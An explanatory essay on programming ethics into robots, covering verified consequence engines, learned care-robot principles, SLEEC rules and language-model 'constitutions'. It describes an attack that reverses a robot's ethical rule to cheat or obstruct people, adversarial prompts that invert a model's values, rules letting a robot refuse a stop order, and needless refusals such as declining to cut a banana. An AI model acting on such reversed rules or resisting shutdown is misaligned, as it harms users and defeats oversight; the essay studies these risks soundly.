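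The researchers first placed the engine in a simulated world of 25 squares, with a hole in the middle and a robot and two humans along one side. At each step the robot could move to any square, and each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The checker proved that the robot always reached its goal. It could not prove that the humans never fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person it needed to reach. It did prove that a person never falls in if the robot detects that they are in danger and has a safe path to them.

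A second tool, which calculates probabilities, found that the first human never fell in this model but the second fell about 72% of the time. The robot's first move always took it to a far corner, which left the hole between it and the second human. The conditional property was still true because the robot had no safe path in those cases. A correct proof can therefore give little information about how many people the robot saves.

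Dennis and colleagues then tested the engine without an environment. They gave it four unnamed actions and tried every possible combination of four bad outcomes for those actions, 65,536 cases in all. They proved that the engine selects an action that it predicts will leave a human in the hole only if it predicts the same for every other action. They proved similar results for the less serious outcomes, so the engine does follow the priorities its designers gave it.

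These proofs cover the engine's choice of action but not the information behind it. If the cameras lose track of a person or the simulator predicts the wrong path, the engine can select the wrong action and still satisfy every theorem. The simulator also predicts only one action ahead, so it cannot detect when a harmless move will leave the robot with only bad options. Someone outside the program has to choose the priorities. The proofs apply to the rewritten engine, not to the software that ran on the e-pucks.

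### A version whose reasoning people can read

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) developed the engine into an "ethical layer" that sits on top of a robot's ordinary controller. The layer still reduced each action to a single number, which made its decisions hard to explain and verify. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019), Bremner, Dennis and colleagues replaced the number with a list of comparisons in a fixed order. They used Asimov's three laws as the code because the laws are familiar and simple, but they say they don't consider them a workable code for real machines.

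The controller proposes tasks, such as walking to a particular object, and the layer simulates each one. If all of them would leave the person too close to danger, a planner adds three new tasks, each taking the robot to a point where it could intercept the person. The layer then compares the tasks, first on the person's distance from danger, then on obedience to any human order, and last on the robot's own safety. If two tasks are good enough on one test, the next test decides between them. An "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder, logs the predictions, the comparisons and the rule that produced the decision, so that an investigator can reconstruct why the robot moved.

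The "good enough" thresholds stop small changes in sensor readings from altering the robot's behaviour, but they would not prevent the dithering seen in 2014. When both options are bad, the layer still selects whichever is slightly better at that moment. The new trials had only one person at risk, so they did not test for this problem again.

Bremner and colleagues used two Nao robots, humanoids about 60 centimetres tall, with one standing in for the person and the other acting as the rescuer. They defined danger as being within a metre of a hazardous object but set the trigger at 1.5 metres to allow for errors in the predicted paths. The extra half-metre reduces misses but causes some false alarms, since the robot will also intervene when a person would have stopped 1.2 metres away. The rescuer also had the advantage of walking about twice as fast as the person.

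The robot behaved as the laws require in every demonstration. It stayed away from the hazard when it had no orders and walked up to the hazard when ordered to. In another trial, the stand-in ordered the robot to go to the hazard and then headed there itself. The robot blocked the stand-in's path until the stand-in stopped, and only then obeyed the order.

That last result would worry anybody who needed to call the robot off. The simulation assumes that people walk in straight lines towards objects and don't know which ones are dangerous. It couldn't distinguish an electrician going to repair a faulty machine from somebody wandering into harm, so the robot would stand in the electrician's way and disregard an order to move aside. Dennis and Fisher doubt that simulation can detect risks to a person's autonomy at all. In their example, a home-support robot has an owner who smokes. The robot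 might check that the owner knows the dangers, which it can only do by asking, but should then leave the owner alone.

The new layer was easier to verify because software automatically translated its rules for the model checker. With two tasks to compare, the checker searched 1,192 states and confirmed that the choice respected the three laws, with each proof taking under a minute. With three tasks, the team gave up on the first attempt after a week. They finished only after adding the assumption that the comparisons never form a cycle, and each proof still took about three days and covered 1.7 million states.

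The assumption matters because the layer selects nothing if task one beats task two, task two beats task three, and task three beats task one. In a supplement, Bremner and colleagues give informal proofs that this cycle cannot occur if distances behave normally. They argue that considering three tasks is enough because the planner adds three. But in the rescue trials the layer compared five tasks, three from the planner and two from the controller. The result probably extends to five because the layer compares tasks in pairs, but the checker did not search that case.

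Bremner and colleagues call the robot the first with formally verified ethical reasoning, "in a simple laboratory test scenario". They note that nobody can prove that a robot in an unpredictable world always does the right thing, only that "its actions are taken for the right reasons".

### One changed line

During this work, Winfield began to doubt whether anyone should use such a robot. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) had two Naos play a version of the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. Two spots on the floor served as the cups, and only the robot with the ethical layer knew which one won. When the other robot, standing in for a human player, headed for the wrong spot, the ethical robot waved its arms to point out the right one, and otherwise it did nothing.

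The researchers then changed the one line of code that determines whose outcome counts and whether the robot should improve it or make it worse. In one version, the robot hurried to the winning spot and blocked the player. In another, it directed the player away from the winning spot, and did nothing when the player was already going the wrong way. They left the rest of the software unchanged, because a robot needs the same predictions to cheat a person as to help one.

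In 2016 Vanderelst and Winfield still favoured building ethical robots, provided that laws governed their use. Winfield wrote in a Robohub post, *The dark side of ethical robots*, that the benefits "far outweigh the risks", but he later wrote in *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* that he was "not so sure". The 2018 version of their paper (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018) is also more pessimistic than the 2016 version. They warn that a dishonest manufacturer might build in behaviour that exploits customers, or an owner or technician might choose bad settings. They were most concerned that an attacker could alter the rules of a whole fleet of driverless cars at once. They conclude that even with strong governance, these risks raise "serious doubts" about giving explicit ethics to robots whose failures can injure people.

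Both versions of the paper discuss a safeguard in which the robot has to confirm its ethical rules with a secure server. In the 2016 version, a failed check would disable the robot, while in the 2018 version it would disable only the ethical layer and leave the robot running without it. Disabling the robot is safer for a Nao on a laboratory floor, but it could be disastrous for a car at speed. Disabling only the layer keeps the car moving, but an attacker could then remove the protection by making the check fail. Vanderelst and Winfield don't expect either version of the safeguard to stop a determined hacker.

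Vanderelst and Winfield's experiment shows that the reversal is easy, which they call "hardly surprising". The claim that explicit ethics makes a robot more dangerous is harder to support. A driverless car without an ethical layer still has to predict where pedestrians will walk in order to avoid them, and an attacker could misuse those predictions too. Vanderelst and Winfield answer that explicit ethics concentrates the robot's behaviour in a few rules, which makes an attack much simpler. That is plausible, but it is a problem for the whole Bristol programme, because a small, separate and readable set of rules also makes a robot possible to verify and explain. Running the model checker again before a robot left the factory would reveal a reversed rule, but it would not protect a robot that somebody altered afterwards.

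### Work since the Bristol robots

Some later work checks the machine while it is running. Bremner and colleagues also describe a runtime monitor, software that watches a working system, which would detect when the world no longer matches the assumptions behind a proof. In *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, Costantini (2024) argues that proofs made before deployment are not enough for agents that learn, because their rules may change. In Costantini's design, the agent regularly checks conditions set by its designer, and repairs or replaces part of its own software if one fails. Costantini also suggests that an agent could refuse to do something its designers had built in if that conflicted with a rule it learned later. This would lose much of what the Bristol team gained, because nobody could read all the rules in advance.

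Formal checks of ethical machines are still uncommon, so *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) reviews the 2015 proof alongside only a few others. The 2025 paper applies fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, to decisions that depend on degrees of risk.

The robot-arm governor that Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut published in 2026 is partly a response to designs like Winfield's. They argue that simulation with fixed rules may adapt poorly to changing surroundings. But their governor scores a written description of the task, so it lacks the prediction of movement that the Bristol rescues depended on.

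## Care robots: rules learned from ethicists or agreed with the people affected

Winfield's team thought ethicists should decide which of two people in danger a robot saves. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, had already turned to ethicists for rules to guide robots that look after older people. Their software infers a general principle from ethicists' verdicts on particular cases. More recently, other researchers have written rules directly, in discussion with lawyers, ethicists, technical experts and, ideally, the people the robot will affect. They call these SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules.

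### A robot that reminds patients to take their medicine

In Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*, the Andersons describe how they programmed Nao, a humanoid robot the Bristol team also used, to bring patients their medicine and remind them to take it. If a patient refuses, the robot can email an overseer, who would usually be a doctor. It has three duties: to prevent the harm a missed dose might cause, to secure the benefit of taking it, and to respect the patient's autonomy. If the robot nags or reports a refusal too soon, it fails to respect the patient's autonomy, but if it does too little, the patient may be harmed or miss the benefit of the medicine.

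The doctor enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm that could follow from missing it, the greatest benefit the patient could lose, and how long each would take to occur. As time passes, the robot recalculates how well each possible action satisfies the duties. It reminds the patient once doing so becomes better than staying silent, and notifies the doctor only when the patient could be harmed or lose considerable benefit.

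Like the Parkinson's governor, this trigger brings in a person and leaves the robot running. Its accuracy depends on the doctor's estimates. The robot will report refusals that didn't matter if the doctor underestimates the time before harm begins, and its message may arrive after the patient is in pain if the doctor overestimates it.

### How the robot compares two actions

The robot describes each action by a list of whole numbers, one for each duty. A positive number means that the action satisfies the duty, a negative number means that it violates it, and a larger number means a greater degree of either. Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, give an example in which a patient refuses a medicine and will come to some harm without it:

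| Duty | Notify the overseer | Do not notify | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise harm | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Respect autonomy | −1 | 1 | −2 |

The robot subtracts the second action's numbers from the first's. Notifying is two degrees better at preventing harm and two degrees worse at respecting autonomy. To decide which difference matters more, the robot applies a principle that the Andersons' software learned from earlier cases. Notifying is preferable if at least one of these conditions holds:

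1. The difference for harm is at least 1.
2. The difference for benefit is at least 3.
3. The difference for harm is at least −1, for benefit at least −3 and for autonomy at least −1.

The first condition holds in this example, so the robot notifies the overseer.

Suppose instead that missing the dose would do no harm and would only deprive the patient of a modest benefit. Notifying might then score 1 for benefit and −1 for autonomy, while not notifying would score −1 for benefit and 1 for autonomy. The differences are 0 for harm, 2 for benefit and −2 for autonomy. None of the three conditions holds, so the robot accepts the refusal. If the benefit were the largest on the scale, notifying would score 2 for benefit and not notifying −2. The difference of 4 would satisfy the second condition, and the robot would send the email. The principle therefore gives more weight to harm than to lost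 benefit.

A later version of the robot chooses among six actions and compares them on seven duties. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017), in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, show the scores for one moment in its day. Every action scores 0 on three of the duties, and the other four are as follows:

| Action | Honour commitments | Stay ready | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
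| Charge the battery | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind the patient | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage with the patient | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn the patient | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify the overseer | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Look for a task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The robot reminds the patient, which is the only action that honours a commitment. Oddly, reminding somebody to take medicine counts as violating the duty to do good, while looking for a task satisfies it. Different scores could lead the same principle to a different action, so whoever assigns the scores has as much influence as the ethicists. Dennis and Fisher point out that the duties range from readiness, which depends mostly on battery charge, to something as abstract as "good". They consider the step from sensor readings to scores particularly under-explored, in this robot and others.

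### How GenEth learns a principle

GenEth, the Andersons' program for learning principles, begins with a principle so general that it treats all actions as equally good (Anderson and Anderson, 2014). An ethicist then enters a case, states which of two actions is better, and lists the duties involved and their degrees. GenEth also stores the case in reverse, as an example of a wrong answer. It raises the minimum differences in the principle until every wrong answer is rejected. If this also excludes a right answer, GenEth adds an alternative condition to cover it.

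The Andersons demonstrate this with a car that can take control from its driver. In the first case, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object, and the ethicist decides that the car should not interfere. The two options differ only in how well they respect the driver's autonomy, so GenEth learns the principle that an action is preferable if it is at most one degree worse than the alternative on that duty. In the second case, the driver is drifting in and out of the lane with nothing ahead, and the ethicist decides that the car should take over. Taking over is two degrees worse for autonomy, which the principle doesn't yet allow, so GenEth adds a second condition. An action is now also preferable if it is at least one degree better at keeping the car in its lane.

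When an ethicist gives opposite verdicts on two cases with identical numbers, GenEth detects the contradiction, and the ethicist has to name a further duty that separates the cases or use a wider scale. This seems to be the program's most useful feature, because it makes people state a reason they might otherwise leave unstated. Anyone who questions the robot's choice can also trace it to a condition in the principle, and then to the cases that condition came from.

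The Andersons use separate conditions because they had earlier proved that a weighted sum could not capture the relationships between the duties. They preferred this kind of learning to statistical methods because it can work with few examples, and cases on which ethicists agree are scarce. The disadvantage is that a few cases can determine much of the system's behaviour. For example, the five conditions of the full driving principle come from six cases.

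### What five ethicists' agreement shows

To test GenEth, the Andersons gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists gave the same answer as GenEth 123 times out of 140 (88%). All five agreed with it on 17 questions, and a majority did on the other 11.

However, GenEth had learned its principles from about 60% of the questions, so only about 11 of the 28 tested it on new cases. One of the five ethicists also worked on the project and agreed with GenEth every time. The other four agreed with it in 95 of 112 answers, or 85%. Guessing between two actions would produce agreement about half the time, so 85% is well above chance.

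The test is reasonable evidence that GenEth can store a group of ethicists' judgements and that other ethicists mostly share them. It is weak evidence about how GenEth would handle new situations, and no evidence about whether a robot can assign the right scores to a real patient. Agreement among five members of one profession also cannot establish that patients would accept the result. For example, ethicists might all think it right to report a missed dose to a doctor, while many patients would see it as informing on them.

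Anderson and Anderson argue that people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another. But their own results make it hard to apply their policy of keeping machines out of disputed decisions to the medication robot. The ethicists disagreed most about whether a health worker should try again to change the mind of a patient who has refused treatment, which is close to the decision the robot has to make when a patient refuses a dose. If the robot were withdrawn, some patients would forget their medicine. Tolmeijer and colleagues argue that banning machines from disputed decisions would also not encourage people to settle their disagreements.

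### Rules with exceptions

SLEEC rules begin with written norms. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) lists human rights instruments, professional codes of conduct, technical standards and ethical theory among their sources. The researchers who write the rules compare these norms with what the robot can do and draft a basic rule wherever an ability raises a concern. They then discuss the draft with experts and other interested people, add exceptions and repeat the process until nobody raises anything new.

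A typical rule has this form:

When [event], then [response] within [time], unless [condition], in which case [another response].

In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) wrote nine such rules for a humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre. Its patients have diabetes and must follow a strict diet and exercise programme. The robot demonstrates exercises, counts repetitions, brings meals and receives each patient's heart rate and glucose readings from a smartwatch. One rule says that if a patient is asleep at mealtime, the robot should wake them gently within five minutes, and otherwise alert a nurse.

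Another rule deals with a conflict between privacy and safety. When a patient is ready to train, the robot greets them and starts the session. If the patient values privacy, it closes the door first. But a closed door can make a warm room dangerous for someone exercising, so at 26°C or above the robot asks permission to leave the door open. If the patient agrees, training starts with the door open. If not, the robot closes the door, alerts the nurse and doesn't start the session.

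GenEth would have scored privacy and harm, then selected an action. Under this rule, the patient can exercise with the door open or skip the session, but cannot exercise in an overheated room. The rule protects both privacy and safety, but the patient may lose the benefit of the exercise.

The robot considers an exception only if all the earlier ones apply, so their order also matters. In the exercise rule, when a patient stops exercising, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute's rest. If the patient did too few repetitions, it encourages them. If it has already encouraged them, it asks on its screen what they would like to do. If the exercise has also caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order so that the robot would not interrupt training unnecessarily, and they leave severe physical problems to its ordinary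 programming. Under this rule alone, the robot would show the next exercise to a patient who completed every repetition and then felt dizzy.

The people affected had little part in writing these rules. De Sanctis and colleagues drafted them and interviewed four academics in computing fields, all of whom had published on SLEEC methods, but no patients or nurses. The interviews improved the rules, and one academic suggested adding that the robot should encourage a patient who complains of tiredness, unless the patient prefers to exercise in silence. A diabetes nurse might have objected that tiredness can be a sign of low blood sugar. The method allows patients and nurses to take part, but this study doesn't show what would happen if they did.

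### Finding conflicts between rules

Two sensible rules can conflict. One might require the robot to close the door for privacy, while another requires it to open the door because the room is hot. A person can notice such a conflict in a list of nine rules, but would struggle with fifty.

De Sanctis and colleagues translate their rules into a formal model that a computer can run and check. They add statements that must always be true, for example that the robot never has to open and close the door at the same time. A simulator then tries random combinations of conditions and reports any that make a statement false. A second tool checks the model, without running it, for rules that would set the same item to two different values at the same moment and for rules that no situation could trigger.

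Random trials can miss a rare combination of circumstances. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023) translated SLEEC rules into classical logic. This lets an engineer use a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, to check whether any situation would require two conflicting actions. If the solver finds one, the engineer can add an exception or rewrite a rule. If it proves that none exists, those two obligations cannot conflict.

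All of these methods require a person to specify which actions are incompatible, such as encouraging a patient and suspending the session at the same time. A rule can also be wrong without containing a conflict. Under the last exception in the published door rule, the robot does nothing if "permission was not asked". Taken literally, this means the robot would never ask for the first time. The phrase was probably meant to be "permission was already asked", but a search for contradictory actions would not reveal the mistake.

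The conditions in the rules can be too sharp. A room counts as too warm at 26°C but not at 25.9°C. Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, propose representing SLEEC rules in fuzzy logic. A robot could then treat a room as slightly too warm, though someone would still have to decide how warm the room must be before the robot acts.

### Enforcing the rules while the robot runs

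Most work on SLEEC rules stops once the rules are consistent. De Sanctis and colleagues also built software that applies them to a working robot, in four steps:

1. A monitor converts sensor data into conditions, such as "the room is too warm".
2. An enforcer passes the conditions to the formal model of the rules, which determines what the robot must do.
3. An executor translates each obligation into tasks.
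4. The robot's own control software carries out the tasks, ahead of anything it had already planned.

Like Arkin's governor, the enforcer is separate from the rest of the robot's software, but it mainly starts actions, such as calling a nurse. Staff can replace the rules without rewriting the robot's program or switching it off, so they can easily adapt them to a patient's wishes. This design also makes it easier for an attacker to insert a bad rule, a danger that Vanderelst and Winfield demonstrated with their shell game.

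To test the system, the researchers generated 750 random combinations of conditions and worked out from the rules what the robot should do in each. The enforcer produced the expected result all 750 times. It took 76.1 milliseconds on average and never more than 104, which is fast enough for a robot that reminds people to eat. The researchers also tried artificial sets of up to 60 rules with as many as 20 clauses each. The time needed to run the model grew roughly with the square of the total number of clauses, so doubling a large set would make this step about four times slower. The step took about 15 milliseconds with a set about the size of the largest published one they considered, which has 39 rules for a car.

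The perfect score shows that the software follows its rules but not that the rules are good, because the researchers derived the right answers from the same rules. If the formal model contains the door rule as printed, a robot that never asked for permission would have passed. The tests also supplied the conditions directly, so the robot never had to work out whether a person was tired, distressed or asleep. The team tried only the exercise rule on ARI, a real humanoid robot, and the prototype could not enforce the minute's rest before the next exercise because it did not yet support time limits.

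### When no permitted action remains

De Sanctis and colleagues divide a robot's possible situations into three regions. In the ethics-respectful region, no rule requires anything of it. In the ethics-critical region, at least one rule applies, and the robot can return to the first region by doing what the rule requires. In the ethics-disregarding region, its behaviour is unacceptable and there is no way back. A robot can end up there because it has no rules, its rules don't cover the situation, or it fails to carry out an obligation.

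The design has no default stop for this last region. Some rules contain their own fallback, such as calling a nurse when a patient doesn't wake up, but the door rule has none if the door jams when the robot has to close it. Gaps in the rules are harder to deal with. When no rule applies, the enforcer treats the situation as safe, which is correct only if the rules are complete. If a patient is in trouble that nobody foresaw, the enforcer produces no obligation and the robot carries on with its exercises.

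GenEth cannot run out of options in this way, because it ranks the available actions and at least one always comes first. But the top-ranked action may still be bad, and the ranking has no minimum standard below which the robot must stop. The Andersons' robot can notify its human overseer only if that action ranks highest.

A suitable safe state for the rehabilitation robot's default stop would be to stand still and keep calling a nurse until someone answers. De Sanctis and colleagues require the robot to reach a stable condition before it changes what it is doing, which would let it put down a tray before responding to an emergency. It could then stand still without endangering anybody, but a patient whose blood sugar is falling would still need help.

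## Written constitutions for robots that run on language models

De Sanctis and colleagues wrote the rehabilitation robot's rules in English, but had to translate them into a formal model before software could apply them. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) recall in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* that roboticists said in 2009 they couldn't build Asimov's laws into a machine because "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" If a language model controls the robot, engineers can skip the translation. They put the rules into the prompt, the text the model receives with each request, and ask the model whether a proposed action breaks them.

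A written constitution works differently from Arkin's ethical governor, in which programmers had to define a cultural landmark before the software could protect one. A language model has learned from its training text that scissors and broken glass are sharp, so a rule about sharp objects covers things that nobody listed. But nobody can prove how the model will apply the rule. The Bristol team could run a model checker on their robot's code because every term in it had an exact meaning. Sentences in a prompt lack that precision, and the language model may misread or ignore them.

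### AutoRT's constitution

Google DeepMind used the term "robot constitution" for the rules in AutoRT, a system for collecting training data. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) reports that 53 robots, most of them wheeled and each with one arm, attempted tasks about 77,000 times in four buildings over seven months. One person usually supervised three to five robots.

The robots generated their own tasks. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, described what the camera showed. A language model with the constitution in its prompt then proposed tasks. A language model received the constitution again in a second request and either assigned each task to one of the robot's control methods or rejected it and named the rule it would break. For example, it rejected a task to cut paper with scissors because of the rule about sharp objects.

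Ahn and colleagues wrote eight fixed rules. Three adapt Asimov's laws, and three forbid tasks that involve living things, sharp objects or electrical equipment. The last two describe the robot's limits: it cannot lift anything heavier than a book or do anything that takes two arms. An optional ninth rule requires the robot to follow a human command if there is one.

The team changed Asimov's laws in two ways. They removed the duty to prevent harm, which Winfield's robot was built to fulfil, because their own robots could do so little. They also ranked self-protection above obedience, because people were more likely to ask for something that would damage a robot than the robots were to endanger people. Read literally, this ranking would let a robot refuse any order that puts it at risk, including an order to stop. But AutoRT's off-switch did not depend on the text. The robots paused if the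 force on a joint passed a threshold, anyone could disengage them with a physical button, and a supervisor kept them in sight unless barriers closed off the area.

To test the filter, the researchers labelled 259 proposed tasks from 64 scenes and judged 31 of them unsuitable. The filter rejected 17 of these and missed 14, nearly half. It also rejected 28 of the 228 acceptable tasks, so most of its 45 rejections were false alarms. All 14 tasks it missed were for human operators to perform by remote control, and the operators refused them.

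A harder test used scenes with people, sharp items and lifelike toy animals. The researchers prompted the model to propose dangerous tasks, and 36 of its 49 proposals were unsafe. A filter without the constitution rejected 4 of the 36. With the constitution, it rejected 34 and kept every safe task, which is good evidence that the written rules affect the model's decisions. The filter did worse when the constitution had already shaped the proposals, rejecting 10 of 15 unsafe tasks and 10 of 35 safe ones, perhaps because the obvious dangers were already gone. Ahn and colleagues warn that a prompt cannot guarantee obedience and that people still have to supervise the robots.

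### Rules generated from imagined accidents

Eight rules cannot cover everything that might go wrong in a kitchen. Sermanet and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, therefore had AI models imagine accidents and write rules to prevent them:

1. A program picks a frame from a video of a robot or person doing an everyday task.
2. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a vision-language model, suggests a change that would make the scene dangerous, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw.
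3. An image generator edits the picture.
4. Gemini invents situations to go with the picture, lists good and bad instructions for each, and writes rules against the bad ones.

One of the resulting rules is "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

A merging program then keeps only the rules that the constitution doesn't already cover and that create no ethical conflict. A model can also amend a rule by inventing a case in which the rule gives the wrong result, then rewriting the rule to fit that case. For instance, Asimov's first law would stop a robot surgeon from operating, since surgery injures the patient. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm.

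The same process produced a test called the ASIMOV benchmark. Some of its questions come from the edited pictures and others from US hospital records of 338,265 injuries in 2023. None of the rules in the image-based constitutions came from the injury records, so the injury questions test whether those rules carry over to new material. The full collection has about 514,000 situations and 2.9 million instructions, but nearly all of it is training material without human labels. The evaluation set has 310 situations, 2,273 instructions and 1,140 human labels.

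### How much the constitutions helped

The main score is the share of instructions on which the model agrees with people about whether the instruction is undesirable. Sermanet and colleagues measured it in a normal mode and in an adversarial mode, in which the prompt tells the model to treat good as bad and bad as good. These are some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro:

| Code in the prompt | Normal | Adversarial | Average |
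|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Nine principles from the AI company Anthropic | 86.4% | 69.8% | 78.1% |
| 128 rules generated from images, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The paper's headline figure of 84.3% is the average of the two modes. In normal mode, the generated rules beat having no code by only about four percentage points. A two-line code called "Good Person", amended once, did better, at 88.8%, and even the three words "Do no harm" scored 86.3%. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that such results may reflect the model's judgement more than the constitution, which seems right.

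On the injury questions, Gemini scored 89.7% with no code and 94.7% with six generated rules. That part of the test has only 163 human labels, so the difference is about eight answers. The effect of a written code also depends on which model applies it. Asimov's laws lowered Gemini's score to 87.6% but raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo from 90.6% to 92.0%.

The constitutions made a much larger difference in adversarial mode, but the comparison is biased in their favour. The adversarial prompt also tells the model to keep strictly to its constitution, which a real attacker would leave out. In addition, a model with a constitution only has to decide whether an instruction breaks a rule, while a model without one has to decide whether the instruction is undesirable, which is the judgement the prompt reverses. Specific rules probably still offer some protection, because a model with corrupted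 values can work out whether a robot has left a fenced area.

The best constitution has about 298,000 characters, as many as a short novel, which makes it slow for the model to process and hard for anyone to check. Yet Sermanet and colleagues want people to review every constitution carefully before using it. A 32-rule version less than a twentieth as long averaged 82.3% and looks like the better choice.

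### Rules that are too broad or too narrow

Sermanet and colleagues also connected the model to a live video call and asked it about objects on a table. It correctly allowed a knife to be used on a banana and refused when a hand was on the board instead. In another trial it refused to cut the banana, citing a rule about fragile items. It also refused to cut an egg, on the grounds that an egg is a living thing. The researchers consider the refusal to cut the banana a failure of common sense, but they treat the egg as a moral question on which people disagree.

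One generated rule forbids touching door handles "without adult supervision". The researchers point out that a health-care centre might want this rule, but that it would trap a household robot in one room. Handwritten rules have the same problem. AutoRT's ban on tasks involving people made sense for robots collecting data in offices, but it would stop the Andersons' robot from bringing a patient medicine.

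Amending the rules doesn't reliably solve this. Five rounds of amendment raised one generated constitution's average score from 68.7% to 80.6%, but ten rounds lowered the average for Asimov's laws from 75.1% to 67.7%. The scores are also a poor guide to where a rule needs work, because they count missed hazards and needless refusals as the same kind of error. AutoRT's smaller test is more useful for setting a trigger because its results are detailed enough to tell the two apart.

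### From judging a picture to stopping a robot

A robot must also recognise danger as it develops and act in time. The second version of the benchmark tests some of this with 319 written scenarios, 287 generated videos and 164 images. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) used it to test the leading models of September 2025 in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* Given a written scenario, the three best models identified the likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. The best models scored only 74% when they had to decide whether a proposed action would remove, reduce or increase the risk. In one scenario, a three-year-old has his grandmother's pill in his mouth, and the model has to decide how telling her would affect the risk of poisoning.

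The models did worse on video than on text, with GPT-5's accuracy falling by 40% and Claude Opus 4.1's by 27%. For each video, the models also had to identify the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer was within half a second of the human one in 56% of the videos. Jindal and colleagues removed cases on which their human raters disagreed, so the scores measure performance on relatively clear dangers.

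Each image question set a physical limit, such as a maximum weight, and the model had to point to objects the robot could safely handle. The models broke the limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Training a Gemini robotics model on 200 further examples, with the reasoning written out, lowered its violation rate below that of every major model tested.

Performance has improved a great deal since then. In July 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that plans a robot's task and passes each step to a separate model that controls the motors. Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, a blog post for a company that sells customer-service AI, lists the values from Google's charts:

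| Model | Follows safety instructions | Detects people within a metre |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 (April 2026) | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |

*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the new model also halted a humanoid robot when a person was nearby and resumed work only once the area was clear. But a score of 93% doesn't show whether the errors were missed people or unnecessary stops. Utomo reports that the model's streaming service accepts one camera frame per second, and a person walking normally covers more than a metre in that time. A robot that relied on this feed alone could receive one frame with nobody close and the next with somebody already within reach.

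A safe plan can also fail when the robot carries it out. A constitution that approves "put the glass on the shelf" doesn't prevent the arm from dropping the glass. In Google's tests, the planner scored 74.0% when it directed a person operating the robot remotely, but only 60.0% when it directed the motor-control model. Utomo suggests that the human operator makes up for vague instructions and bad grasps.

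Google's newest benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, addresses part of this problem by testing whether the planner refuses unsafe steps, predicts which tasks are impossible and asks a person for help when it is uncertain (Parada 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). The survey *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends weighing requests for help against the time people take to respond and the burden on them. A robot that asks too often would score well on caution, but its owner would soon stop reading the questions.

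Other researchers place further checks between the plan and the movement. *LEASH* (2026) introduces a safety layer in which the planner and three separate gates all use the same safety policy. The layer reduced risk in tests on 92 simulated tasks and 13 tasks with physical robots. Sharing one policy prevents the gates from contradicting one another, but a hazard missing from the policy could pass through all of them. Google DeepMind combines its written code with other safeguards. *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the others should cover. In the model card for its new planner, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), the company tells users not to use its robotics models for safety-critical work, including health care.

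### China's draft ethics standard

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology is preparing a code that would have the force of law. On 2 December 2026 it proposed a mandatory ethics standard for humanoid robots that work closely with people, for example in home care, childcare and public services. Stan (2026), in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*, reports these requirements:

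- A robot must make clear that it is a robot for as long as it is switched on.
- It must not encourage users to become emotionally dependent on it.
- Users must be able to turn off its emotional mode with one touch.
- Users must agree in advance to any intimate physical contact.
- In private settings, the robot needs informed consent and automatic safeguards for data. It must encrypt biometric data, delete stored data within set time limits, and lose all its data when it is scrapped.
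- Each robot must carry a tamper-proof identifier so that investigators can trace an incident to whoever is responsible.

The robot makers UBTech, Unitree and Agibot are helping to draft the standard, which is not yet in force. The public can comment on it from 3 to 9 December. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China wants every humanoid robot to have a one-click off switch* (2026) reports that the ministry believes it would be the first mandatory national ethics standard for humanoids. The final version may not come soon, since AiSeek's *China's humanoid-robot draft proposes one-touch emotional-mode control* (2026), a news summary, gives an 18-month drafting cycle.

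The draft would cover conduct that a benchmark built from injury reports cannot detect. For example, the maker of the reminder robot that reproached a woman for sending it away would probably have to change the robot. But the ban on encouraging dependence will be hard to turn into a trigger, because an inspector can check whether a robot has an identifier or a switch but has no obvious way to measure when companionship becomes "excessive", the ministry's word.

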